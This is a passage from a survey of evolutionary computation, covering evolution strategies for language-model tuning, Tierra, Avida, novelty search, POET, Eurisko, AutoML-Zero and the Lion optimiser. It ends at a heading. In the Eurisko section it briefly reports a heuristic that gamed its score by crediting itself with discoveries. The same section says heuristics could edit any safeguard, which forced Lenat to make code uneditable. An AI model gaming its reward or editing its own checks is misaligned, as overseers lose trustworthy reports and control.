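Averaging explains most of this. It largely cancels the sideways movements of the 30 copies but keeps their movement along the gradient. Because of this cancellation and the small step, the updated model lies only about 1/11 as far from the parent as each copy does with their settings. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the updated model loses only about 1/120 as much to curvature as a typical copy.

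The copies' scores are still informative because random vectors with billions of components all have almost the same length. All the copies therefore lose about the same amount to curvature, and their scores differ mainly because of direction. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 directions at several noise sizes. Directions that did relatively well with large noise tended to do so with small noise too. Training with less noise produced some copies that beat the parent, but progress was much slower because the differences in score were too small to measure reliably.

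In a simple quadratic model with no measurement error, the expected gain from one update is roughly α*G* − α²*C*/2*n*, where *G* is the slope and *C* is the curvature summed over all directions. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, and a billion weights that barely affect the score add almost nothing to *C*. So 30 copies can be enough if the score depends strongly on relatively few directions.

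Experiments with different population sizes fit this account. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with a population of 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were much less sensitive to the number of copies. If performance depended on the ratio of parameters to copies, the larger models would have needed more copies.

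The number of copies needed also depends on the type of score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work succeeded with a single pair of copies when the score was graded, whereas right-or-wrong scores seemed to need about 30. If most copies get the same score, comparing them doesn't show which way to change the parameters. This is the same partial-credit problem as in the bit-string examples.

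*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that evolving all the weights directly at this scale is "ineffective and unstable", because most of each update is at right angles to the useful direction, and proposes searching a much smaller space. The premise about the updates is correct, but the results on Countdown and Sudoku show that evolving all the weights can still work.

However, sideways movement may cause a different problem. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports that models tuned on Countdown gradually lost an earlier skill, and that their weights moved about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO. Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect performance on Countdown may still affect the model's other skills. The experiment tracked only one earlier skill, so it doesn't show how widespread the damage is.

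### Whether gradient descent has to come first

All of these language models had already been pretrained, meaning that gradient descent had adjusted their weights to predict a very large amount of text. Some evidence suggests that pretraining is what makes them easy to tune by random changes. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola made versions of a model by adding noise to its weights once, kept the best ones, and chose each answer by a vote among them. For large pretrained models, this worked about as well as standard tuning methods. In small models, helpful changes were so rare that finding them required a more structured search, such as gradient descent.

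The helpful changes are not always easy to find in larger models either. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at each of several noise sizes on 18 models and kept the best 20. On school mathematics problems, some of the selected changes also helped on new questions in 12 of the models. On average, only a fifth of the selected changes helped on new questions.

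In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) question whether changing the weights matters. They left the model unchanged and added a random bias to its output scores, making some words more likely and others less. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. They conclude that the gains can come from producing varied answers and then selecting and voting. This criticism applies to a single round of random changes, not directly to the hundreds of updates in an evolution strategy, but it suggests that some of the improvement comes from drawing out abilities the model already has.

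Small populations can also work without pretraining, at least on an easy task. Dailey and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network with 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 16 copies per update. The parent improved even though the copies again did worse than it for nearly all of training. So the averaging effect does not depend on pretraining, but this network is about 100,000 times smaller than the language models.

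Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EA4LLM*, claim to have pretrained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with an evolution strategy, but the evidence is weak. Their algorithm starts from an already pretrained model, though elsewhere they describe training Qwen-style models from the pretraining stage. They used up to 10,000 lines of text from novels. They show that the prediction error fell, but don't compare it with the error that gradient descent reaches.

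The largest clear case of evolving a network's weights from a random start appears to be a language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained with EGGROLL. By their formula, it has about 4.9 million parameters, slightly more than the Atari networks of 2017. It predicts text one character at a time and uses only 8-bit integers, which makes it awkward to train with backpropagation. A population of two did far worse than larger ones on the same data, and the best result came from a population of 1,048,576, or about one copy for every five parameters.

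That result was 3.40 bits per byte of text, where lower is better and guessing uniformly among possible bytes would score 8. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation on equally large batches of text, reached 3.58. However, it was trained with a basic version of gradient descent, without the refinements language models normally use. The evolved model also needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

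## Evolution without a fixed goal in Tierra, Avida and POET

In the systems described so far, someone chose a goal in advance, such as a circuit with a given response or a high score on Countdown, and the search had nothing left to improve once it reached that goal. Since about 1990, a small group of researchers has tried to build systems that, like natural evolution, never finish. Some removed the fitness function and let self-copying programs compete for space. Others rewarded candidates for being different, or built systems that generate their own problems.

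These systems produced parasites, cheats and ways of walking that nobody had designed, but in most of them the novelty eventually dwindled. Several researchers have claimed that their own systems achieved open-ended evolution, but there is no general agreement that any run has matched nature.

### Programs that compete for processor time

Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, has no fitness function. Its organisms are small programs that copy themselves, and a program is fit if its copies spread. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that selection by a fixed rule can never be as creative as natural selection, because it does not let organisms find their own ways of succeeding.

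Tierra simulates a computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first program, which is 80 instructions long, by hand. It finds its own beginning and end, reserves a free block of memory, copies itself there and starts the copy running. The programs take turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that cause errors. The simulator flips a bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so one in every 12 to 30 copies of the first program contains a copying error.

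Most such errors would break an ordinary program, so Ray designed a language of only 32 instructions, with no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern, and the computer searches nearby memory for the matching one.

This way of jumping made parasites possible, because a program in Tierra can run its neighbours' code, though it cannot overwrite it. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. The offspring searched for one, found a neighbour's and used it. They were shorter than their hosts and multiplied faster. Once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, and the hosts recovered.

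Evolution later produced 79-instruction programs that resisted these parasites, then a 51-instruction parasite that could invade them. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, and then 27-instruction cheats that sat between two of these programs and intercepted the processor. Ray did not program any of these relationships.

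Parasites also helped keep the population diverse. Ray switched off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of host. Eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Ray described all this as open-ended evolution, but his longer runs levelled off. The longest executed 2.86 billion instructions, which took about two days on the larger machines he used. When neither large nor small programs had an advantage, most programs stayed around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions long within another million or two executed instructions, and Ray never saw them move to a substantially different range. When he favoured large programs, they usually stopped growing in the upper hundreds, although in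 one run they passed 23,000 instructions. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, a 2003 paper, Russell Standish writes that Tierra and the later system Avida produce a rich diversity at first, "yet ultimately peter out".

A likely reason is that programs in Tierra had little to do except compete for memory and processor time, so most of the novelty came from programs exploiting each other's copying routines. Ray hoped that this novelty would lead to more, since every new organism changes the conditions for the others, but there may be few ways to exploit a copying routine.

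Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself, but such programs can also arise on their own. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random programs in several simple languages. In one version, the simulator repeatedly joins two short programs into one that can overwrite parts of itself, runs it, and splits it back into two. Nothing scores the programs, yet self-copying ones tend to appear, even without random mutation. The researchers report that the dynamics then become increasingly complex.

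The first step, getting programs to copy themselves, may be easier than it sounds. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up on the 2024 system, thanks a colleague for pointing out that randomness finds them quickly. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the rules for running the programs stay fixed. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how copying begins than of whether evolution continues afterwards.

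### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida also runs self-copying programs that compete for processor time, but a program can speed itself up by reading in numbers and performing logical functions on them. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test how evolution builds something complicated.

Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs in Avida for performing any of nine functions. Performing the simplest doubled a program's speed, and performing the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and returns a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. A program earns the reward only if all 32 bits are right. The only logical instruction in Avida is NAND, which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write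 for it had 19 instructions.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though each tested about 21 million different programs, compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned a reward. They tested more because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. But a program that performed part of EQU gained nothing, so selection did not preserve the parts. This is close to the needle-in-a-haystack problem in the bit-string examples.

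No particular intermediate step was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions, and at least one population evolved EQU in each case. The populations also took very different routes, with between 51 and 721 genetic changes separating the original program from the first one that performed EQU. In the population they studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which the program also needed for simpler functions or for copying itself.

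Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. In the same population, one mutation disabled one of the simple functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The same thing happened in two of the other 22 successful populations. An algorithm that always rejects a child worse than its parent would have had to make both changes at once.

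Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such functions. This is convincing as a reply about biology, but in this experiment the researchers supplied the intermediate steps. A population that performed all nine rewarded functions, as the closely studied one eventually did, could not gain more reward by evolving a tenth.

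### Rewarding difference instead of progress

Nobody knows in advance which intermediate steps will lead to the solution of a hard problem. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, a co-inventor of NEAT, argued that measuring progress towards the goal can mislead the search for these steps, because they often do not resemble the goal. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from the history of technology. Microwave ovens came from radar research. Improving the abacus would not have led to computers, which depended on vacuum tubes that people had invented for other purposes.

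Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, ignores the goal. The user decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour, and the program keeps an archive of earlier behaviours. A candidate's score is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. A robot that fails in a new way therefore scores better than one that fails in a familiar way, even if the second robot comes slightly closer to success.

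Their best-known test used a simulated robot in a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing at a short straight-line distance from the exit. In the harder maze, this led them into dead ends near the exit, because the correct route first leads away from it. Novelty search compared robots only by where they finished. It solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the version that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in three.

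Novelty search worked here because the maze's walls limited where robots could finish. After robots had stopped in all the dead ends, the main way to finish somewhere new was to go further along the correct route. In a space where most new behaviours are useless, the search could spend all its time on useless ones. It also matters that the user chose to describe behaviour by finishing position, which is closely related to solving a maze. The historical examples show that aiming at a goal can fail, but not how often, because the list doesn't include inventions that someone aimed at and achieved.

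MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, selects for quality as well as variety. For a walking robot, the user might choose speed and step height as two features and divide their possible values into a grid. The program copies a stored candidate at random, alters the copy, tests it and finds its square in the grid. The new candidate takes the square if the square is empty or its occupant has a lower score. Candidates therefore compete only with others that behave similarly, and the archive keeps the best one of each kind.

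The archive also lets a candidate that is mediocre at one thing become the ancestor of one that is good at another. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a related system that evolved pictures and kept a separate place in its archive for each category an image classifier could recognise. Successful pictures often had ancestors from categories that seemed unrelated to their own.

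However, the problems in both methods stay fixed, so a robot that has learned every way to move around a maze has nothing more to learn there. Wang and colleagues concluded in the 2019 paper that the environment has to change as well.

### Courses that evolve with the walkers

POET, which Wang and colleagues developed at Uber, evolves problems together with their solutions. Each problem is a two-dimensional obstacle course described by a few numbers, such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness. Each solution is a small neural network, with about 2,800 parameters, that controls a two-legged walker. A run starts with flat ground and a random network.

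POET then repeats three operations. It creates new courses by altering existing ones whose walkers already do well, discards any that are too easy or too hard, and keeps the most unusual of the rest. It trains each walker on its own course, using an evolution strategy. It occasionally tests each walker on the other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there. In the 2019 experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses active and retired the oldest when it needed room.

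In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET then created a version of the course with small stumps, and a copy of the walker kept tripping on them until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later transferred the copy back to the flat course, where it outperformed the original and kept improving, eventually scoring 349. The crouching walker, which would have had to get worse before it learned to stand, reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

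Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours were necessary by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using the same evolution strategy. To pass, a walker had to reach the end and score at least 230. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers advanced to a difficult obstacle and then stood still, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

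Training on a gradual series of courses, from flat ground to the target, worked better. With as much training as POET had used, agents trained this way often solved the easier targets but failed on the harder ones. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest class. *Enhanced POET* repeated the comparison with direct training and gradual series on new courses, and added PPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the Countdown experiments. The result on the harder courses was the same.

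These comparisons are biased because the targets were courses that POET had happened to solve. They show that POET can solve courses that direct training cannot, but not that it would do better on a course someone chose in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target.

The original POET could also run out of courses. It described each course with a list of numbers that allowed only a few kinds of obstacle and set a maximum size for each, and the walker's body never changed. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues replaced the list with a small network that generates the terrain, and used NEAT to make the network more complex over time. They also needed a new way to tell whether a course was different, so they compared how the existing walkers ranked on each course. If the walkers rank in a different order on a new course, it probably tests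 a different skill. For example, a walker that lifts one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first among stumps.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers when created and that POET eventually solved. In the original version, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. In the enhanced version, it rose more slowly after 30,000 rounds but was still rising at 60,000, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses needing more training. They expect the count to stop rising eventually, because this walker can physically cross only so many courses.

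### From obstacle courses to tasks written in code

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune, who also worked on POET, proposed a much larger project based on the same idea. He contrasted the usual approach, in which people design the parts of an AI system, with an AI-generating algorithm that would learn to produce general AI by itself. This algorithm would need to find the architecture of the networks, find the algorithms by which they learn, and generate environments worth learning in. Clune thought either approach might produce general AI first, and he took the second seriously because of the precedent of natural evolution.

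POET is an early attempt at generating environments. Its designers fixed the size of the walkers' networks and the method that trained them, so it did not address the other two parts.

Even if a system could generate any environment, most environments would not be worth learning in. After a gap three metres wide, a gap of 3.01 metres is technically new, and a system could produce such variations for ever. *OMNI* (2023) uses a model trained on large amounts of human-generated data to decide which tasks are interesting, and also checks which ones an agent can currently learn. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or only by how fast the agents were learning them.

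*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also uses a language model to create the tasks. Given an archive of earlier tasks, the model describes a new one in words, then writes the program that simulates it and checks whether the agent has succeeded. This removes POET's restriction to one kind of terrain, since the model can describe anything the simulator can represent. But the simulator's physics remains fixed, and the standard for which tasks are interesting comes from people. Natural evolution had neither a judge nor a record of human culture, so the system's success would not show that evolution from scratch can work. Later systems have used a similar archive for coding agents that rewrite their own code.

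### How to tell whether novelty continues

The most widely used measures of open-ended evolution go back to Mark Bedau and Norman Packard in the 1990s. They record how long components of a population, such as genes or whole genotypes, persist. If a component lasts much longer than chance would explain, selection is probably preserving it. Under a test that Bedau and colleagues published in 1998, a system's evolution counts as unbounded only if new components of this kind keep appearing. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls this the best available method, but notes that it doesn't show whether novelty builds on earlier novelty.

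At least one artificial system has passed the test. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that the test classified evolution in Geb, his simulated world of agents with evolving neural networks, as unbounded. Other researchers did not conclude that the problem was solved, and kept looking for better measures.

One difficulty is that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entity they have already specified, as *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) explains. A program that counted genes in early life, for example, would not have recorded the appearance of multicellular organisms as anything special. MODES, a set of measures from 2019, is meant to estimate how much room a system still has for change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety. But some of its measures make sense only in Avida, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in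 Random Boolean Networks*.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as open-endedness. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three kinds, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) states that no single simple test exists. Under a lenient definition, several systems qualify. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, as long as the observer is human. Wang and colleagues called the enhanced POET a "definitive demonstration of open-endedness", even though they expected it to run out of courses. Their claim is reasonable if it means that POET kept producing and solving new problems for 60,000 rounds, but the run does not show that the process could continue indefinitely or lead beyond walking.

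The more common view is that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) repeats this assessment, which Stanley made in 2019, and notes that earlier work suggested a system needs a very large range of possible forms, interactions between organisms, and organisation at several levels.

Wang and colleagues attribute the end of POET's progress to the simulated world rather than the algorithm. Their results support this, since the original POET stopped progressing when the courses ran out and progress lasted longer when they provided more. It is harder to test whether a richer world would be enough, because a finite run cannot prove that novelty will continue or that it has ended. In one of Ray's runs, the programs stayed around 80 instructions long while the system executed 1.44 billion instructions,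 then suddenly grew to several times that length.

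## Evolving the learning algorithm, from Eurisko to AutoML-Zero

In most evolutionary searches, a programmer writes the variation operator, and it stays the same throughout. Researchers have long hoped to let the program change the operator too, so that it could get better at searching. Others have used evolution to design learning algorithms, which might then speed up AI research.

The most widely used product of this work is probably Lion, a rule for training neural networks that Google has used in its search advertising. Lion did not improve the search that found it, however. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, provides the best evidence of a system improving its own later searches, but its author was deleting the program's bad rules every morning.

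### Rules that rewrite rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program Douglas Lenat built in 1976. AM invented mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of LISP code. For example, it could generalise "set of sets" by replacing "set" with "list" in the code that recognises one. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute AM's power to the many heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guided it. The heuristics stayed the same while AM's concepts grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and AM's changes to the code produced fewer and fewer useful results. Lenat decided that AM needed new heuristics, and that a program could discover them the same way it discovered concepts.

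This took Lenat about six years. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reports that the first attempts were terrible because each heuristic was two large blocks of code, and almost any change broke them. He split the blocks into many small fields with specific purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. After that, a small change often produced another heuristic that made sense. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another.

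In one case, Eurisko used a heuristic for generalising any rule that had often succeeded. It applied the heuristic to a rule known as H12 and replaced an AND in the rule's conditions with an OR. The new rule's conditions were met more often, but it was useful no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It then kept records of how well they worked.

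Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of futuristic ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to most human players' fleets. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for making further changes. Its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small missiles, won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

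Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

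Some evidence suggests that Eurisko's rules improved its later searches. From the 1981 competition, it had learned that the best design choices were often just short of extreme. In 1982, this rule helped it quickly find a ship with almost no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. In a separate simulation of animal evolution, Eurisko found that certain traits tended to change together in successful offspring, and it made later mutations more likely to change them together. Lenat reports fast progress with such rules and almost none with random mutations. This is an improvement in evolvability, but he gives no figures for it, and he did not compare Traveller runs with and without his daily selection.

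Eurisko's improvement did not keep building on itself. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the mathematics it was studying. Lenat also let Eurisko try to improve its own control code, but its changes always introduced bugs. One heuristic earned almost the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Since the heuristics could also edit any safeguard, Lenat had to make a small part of the code uneditable.

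A person also had to enter the concepts and starting heuristics for every new subject. According to LessWrong, this limitation led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that AM had once made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed.

### Programs that make their own offspring

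In his 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to its own variation operators. The operators would be programs, and a second level of evolution would vary them and keep those that produced better offspring. A third level could evolve the second level's operators, and so on. *Evolving the Structure of Evolution Strategies* (2016) describes later systems in which each of several levels evolves the program used in the level below and possibly its own.

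Each added level multiplies the computation, because scoring an operator requires running a search with it. If one search takes 1,000 evaluations, comparing 1,000 operators takes a million, and comparing 1,000 ways of evolving operators takes a billion. Search results also vary by chance, so a fair comparison needs repeated runs. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the improved operators also work on many other problems. *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms using Linear Genetic Programming* (2021), which goes only one level up, evolves separate algorithms for optimising functions, planning a travelling salesman's route and solving an assignment problem.

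Lee Spector, who developed the Push language used in PushGP, avoided the separate levels. *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* (Spector and Robinson, 2002) introduced autoconstructive evolution with a system called Pushpop. In this approach, each program contains both a candidate solution and the code that produces its children. Programs that make better children leave more successful descendants, so selection also acts on how programs reproduce. *Towards Practical Autoconstructive Evolution* (2010) argues for this approach partly because fixed operators are unlikely to suit every problem.

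Pushpop showed that autoconstructive evolution, in which programs produce their own offspring, could work. On symbolic regression problems, most populations soon became able to reproduce and then improved in fitness. But autoconstructive systems built before 2016 solved only fairly simple problems. They did worse than ordinary genetic programming, which starts with variation operators that people have refined, while an autoconstructive population has to discover good operators and keep them as its programs change. An autoconstructive system from 2016 sometimes solved harder problems. These systems have evolved workable methods of variation, but no one has demonstrated that one good method leads to a series of better ones.

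### A learning algorithm in three functions

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used evolution to write complete machine-learning algorithms. Like Lenat and Schmidhuber, they aimed to find learning algorithms, but they dropped the requirement that the programs improve themselves.

An algorithm in AutoML-Zero consists of three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer from an example's inputs, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. The evaluator runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then tests Predict alone on new examples. Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, could look like this:

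```
Setup     s2 = 0.1             learning rate
Predict   s1 = dot(v0, v1)     inputs times weights
Learn     s3 = s0 - s1         correct answer minus prediction
          s3 = s3 * s2         scale the error
          v2 = s3 * v0         change to each weight
          v1 = v1 + v2         new weights
```

The weights in v1 start at zero. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the correct answer is 5, the first prediction is 0 and the error is 5. Learn changes the weights to 0.5 and 1, so the next prediction for the same example is 2.5. If the last line stored its result in v3 instead of v1, the program would calculate the right change but never apply it to the weights, so it would score no better than a program without a Learn function.

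Good algorithms are rare in AutoML-Zero's search space. On simple linear data, Real and colleagues made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each function at the length of a known solution. Random search still found only one algorithm in 10 million that did better than a hand-written one. On other simple tasks, good algorithms were as rare as one in a trillion. Evolution found them about five times as efficiently as random search on the easiest task. Its advantage grew as the tasks became harder, and on nonlinear data random search found no good algorithms.

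In its main experiments, AutoML-Zero starts with a population of empty programs. In each round, it removes the oldest program and copies the best of ten others drawn at random. It usually mutates the copy by adding or deleting an instruction, changing an instruction's inputs or output, or rewriting a whole function at random. Because it removes the oldest program rather than the worst, a lineage survives only if its descendants keep scoring well.

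Real and colleagues needed speed more than clever mutations. They used small tasks, stopped testing weak programs early, and reused earlier scores for programs that behaved identically to ones already tested. Each processor core could then get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, their largest experiment, with 10,000 processes each on its own core, would get through 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates, in a standard five-day run.

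### What AutoML-Zero rediscovered

In AutoML-Zero's best-known result, evolution produced a two-layer neural network together with the backpropagation code to train it. Small networks with random weights generated the data, so a solution of this kind had to exist. When Real and colleagues scored programs on data from a single such network, evolution wrote that network's weights directly into the program. When they used many networks with different weights, no fixed set of weights could fit them all, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights.

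This result depended on more help than the name AutoML-Zero suggests. Real and colleagues again fixed the length of each function and allowed only operations that appear in two-layer networks. Evolution still had to put the operations in a working order, which random search could not do. However, evolution did not find backpropagation in the full search space in that experiment.

They removed these restrictions for a second experiment, in which programs learned to distinguish pairs of image categories. The search could now use up to 58 operations in each of Predict and Learn, all from school-level mathematics and none designed to calculate derivatives. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best one classified 84.1% of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network. It computed gradients correctly,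 scaled them to a fixed length and combined weights from different stages of training, all of which were techniques that people already used.

The search could adapt an existing learning algorithm to its task as well as assemble a new one. When the population started with a working neural network and training was limited to ten passes through a small dataset, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that decreased over time. With 100 passes, only three of 30 did.

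The designers still supplied the training loop, the memory layout, the tasks and the division of each program into three functions. They also wrote the mutation and selection rules, which the programs could not change. The programs could not contain loops and processed one example at a time, so evolution had to discover each network layer separately. They also could not represent convolution, a standard component of image networks. The evolved programs were better at classifying images, but they could not write programs, and nothing they learned made the next run of AutoML-Zero faster.

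### Lion in practice

Chen, Liang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AutoML-Zero, tackled a smaller problem in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They evolved only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights, and started from AdamW, a standard optimiser, instead of an empty program. Random search had tested over 2 million programs without finding any as good as AdamW.

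Each search used 100 of Google's TPU chips for about three days. The main difficulty was that the search tested optimisers on tasks lasting at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were over 10,000 times as large. After a while, optimisers often improved on the small tasks but got worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising candidates on a series of larger tasks and discarded those that failed. They then simplified the winning program by hand, removing arcsine and hyperbolic cosine functions that served no useful purpose.

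The result was Lion. With *g* as the current gradient, *m* as a running average of past gradients, η as the step size and λ as the strength of a pull towards zero, it updates the weights *w* as follows:

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − η(sign(*c*) + λ*w*)

*m*<sub>new</sub> = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which also stores a running average of each weight's squared gradient.

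In Chen and colleagues' tests, Lion improved the accuracy of some image models by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computation needed to pretrain others by up to a factor of five. The gains were smaller on large, high-quality datasets. Language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters had the same prediction error whether they were trained with Lion or with Adafactor, another standard optimiser.

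Later tests on language models found that Lion offered modest benefits at most. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) cites a comparison on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters that found little difference between Lion, Adam and other methods. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Lion benefited from larger batches, but AdEMAMix did best in longer runs on a small model. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) still describes Adam and AdamW as the standard choices.

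Better optimisers than AdamW seem to exist. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that SOAP and Muon, both designed by people, consistently outperformed it on models with billions of parameters. Both belong to a broad class of higher-order methods, and Chen and colleagues had acknowledged that their search language lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order optimisers. That language may therefore have excluded some of the most useful discoveries before the search began.

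The evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept part of Adam's method for adapting the step size. This suggests that Lion's main feature was not just luck. But the search scored optimisers on runs of only 500 steps, and the experience with Lion shows how easily such results fail on larger tasks.

Lion could not speed up its own search by training test networks faster, because each candidate optimiser had to train its own networks. But it could be the starting program for another search. Chen and colleagues did something similar when progress stalled. They restarted the search from the best program so far and made further gains, but they kept the same mutations and selection rule.

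### A learning rule found by gradients

Researchers can also search for learning algorithms with gradient descent instead of evolution. In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a reinforcement learning rule they had found mainly this way. The rule is a neural network that determines how an agent changes its behaviour and predictions. Many agents learned with it in different environments, and the system backpropagated through their learning steps to estimate how changing the rule would affect their later rewards. A rule found this way on 57 Atari games outperformed leading hand-designed rules on those games and also worked well in environments it had not been trained on.

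AutoML-Zero and Lion could not use this method directly because there is no gradient for adding a line to a program. Oh and colleagues made the rule a network so that they could adjust all its weights at once instead of testing random changes, but a network is harder to read and simplify than Lion's three lines. Chen and colleagues noted in 2023 that earlier learned optimisers of this type often failed on models much larger than those used to train them. Oh and colleagues' rule performed better outside its training conditions, but the researchers designed the method that trained it, and the rule did not improve that method.

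## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, where a language model writes the mutations

AutoML-Zero edited programs at random. Most random edits break a program or leave its score unchanged, so it compensated by testing trillions of programs. Since 2022, researchers have instead used a large language model (LLM) to write the edits, because it has learned from human code what a sensible change looks like. The rest of the evolutionary loop is much the same.

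The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. It needs thousands of candidates instead of trillions, and it has improved a number of mathematical records, mostly by small amounts. Google also reports that AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the company's Gemini language models by 1%. But someone has to write an automatic test for each problem, and many problems don't have one.

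### From random edits to informed ones

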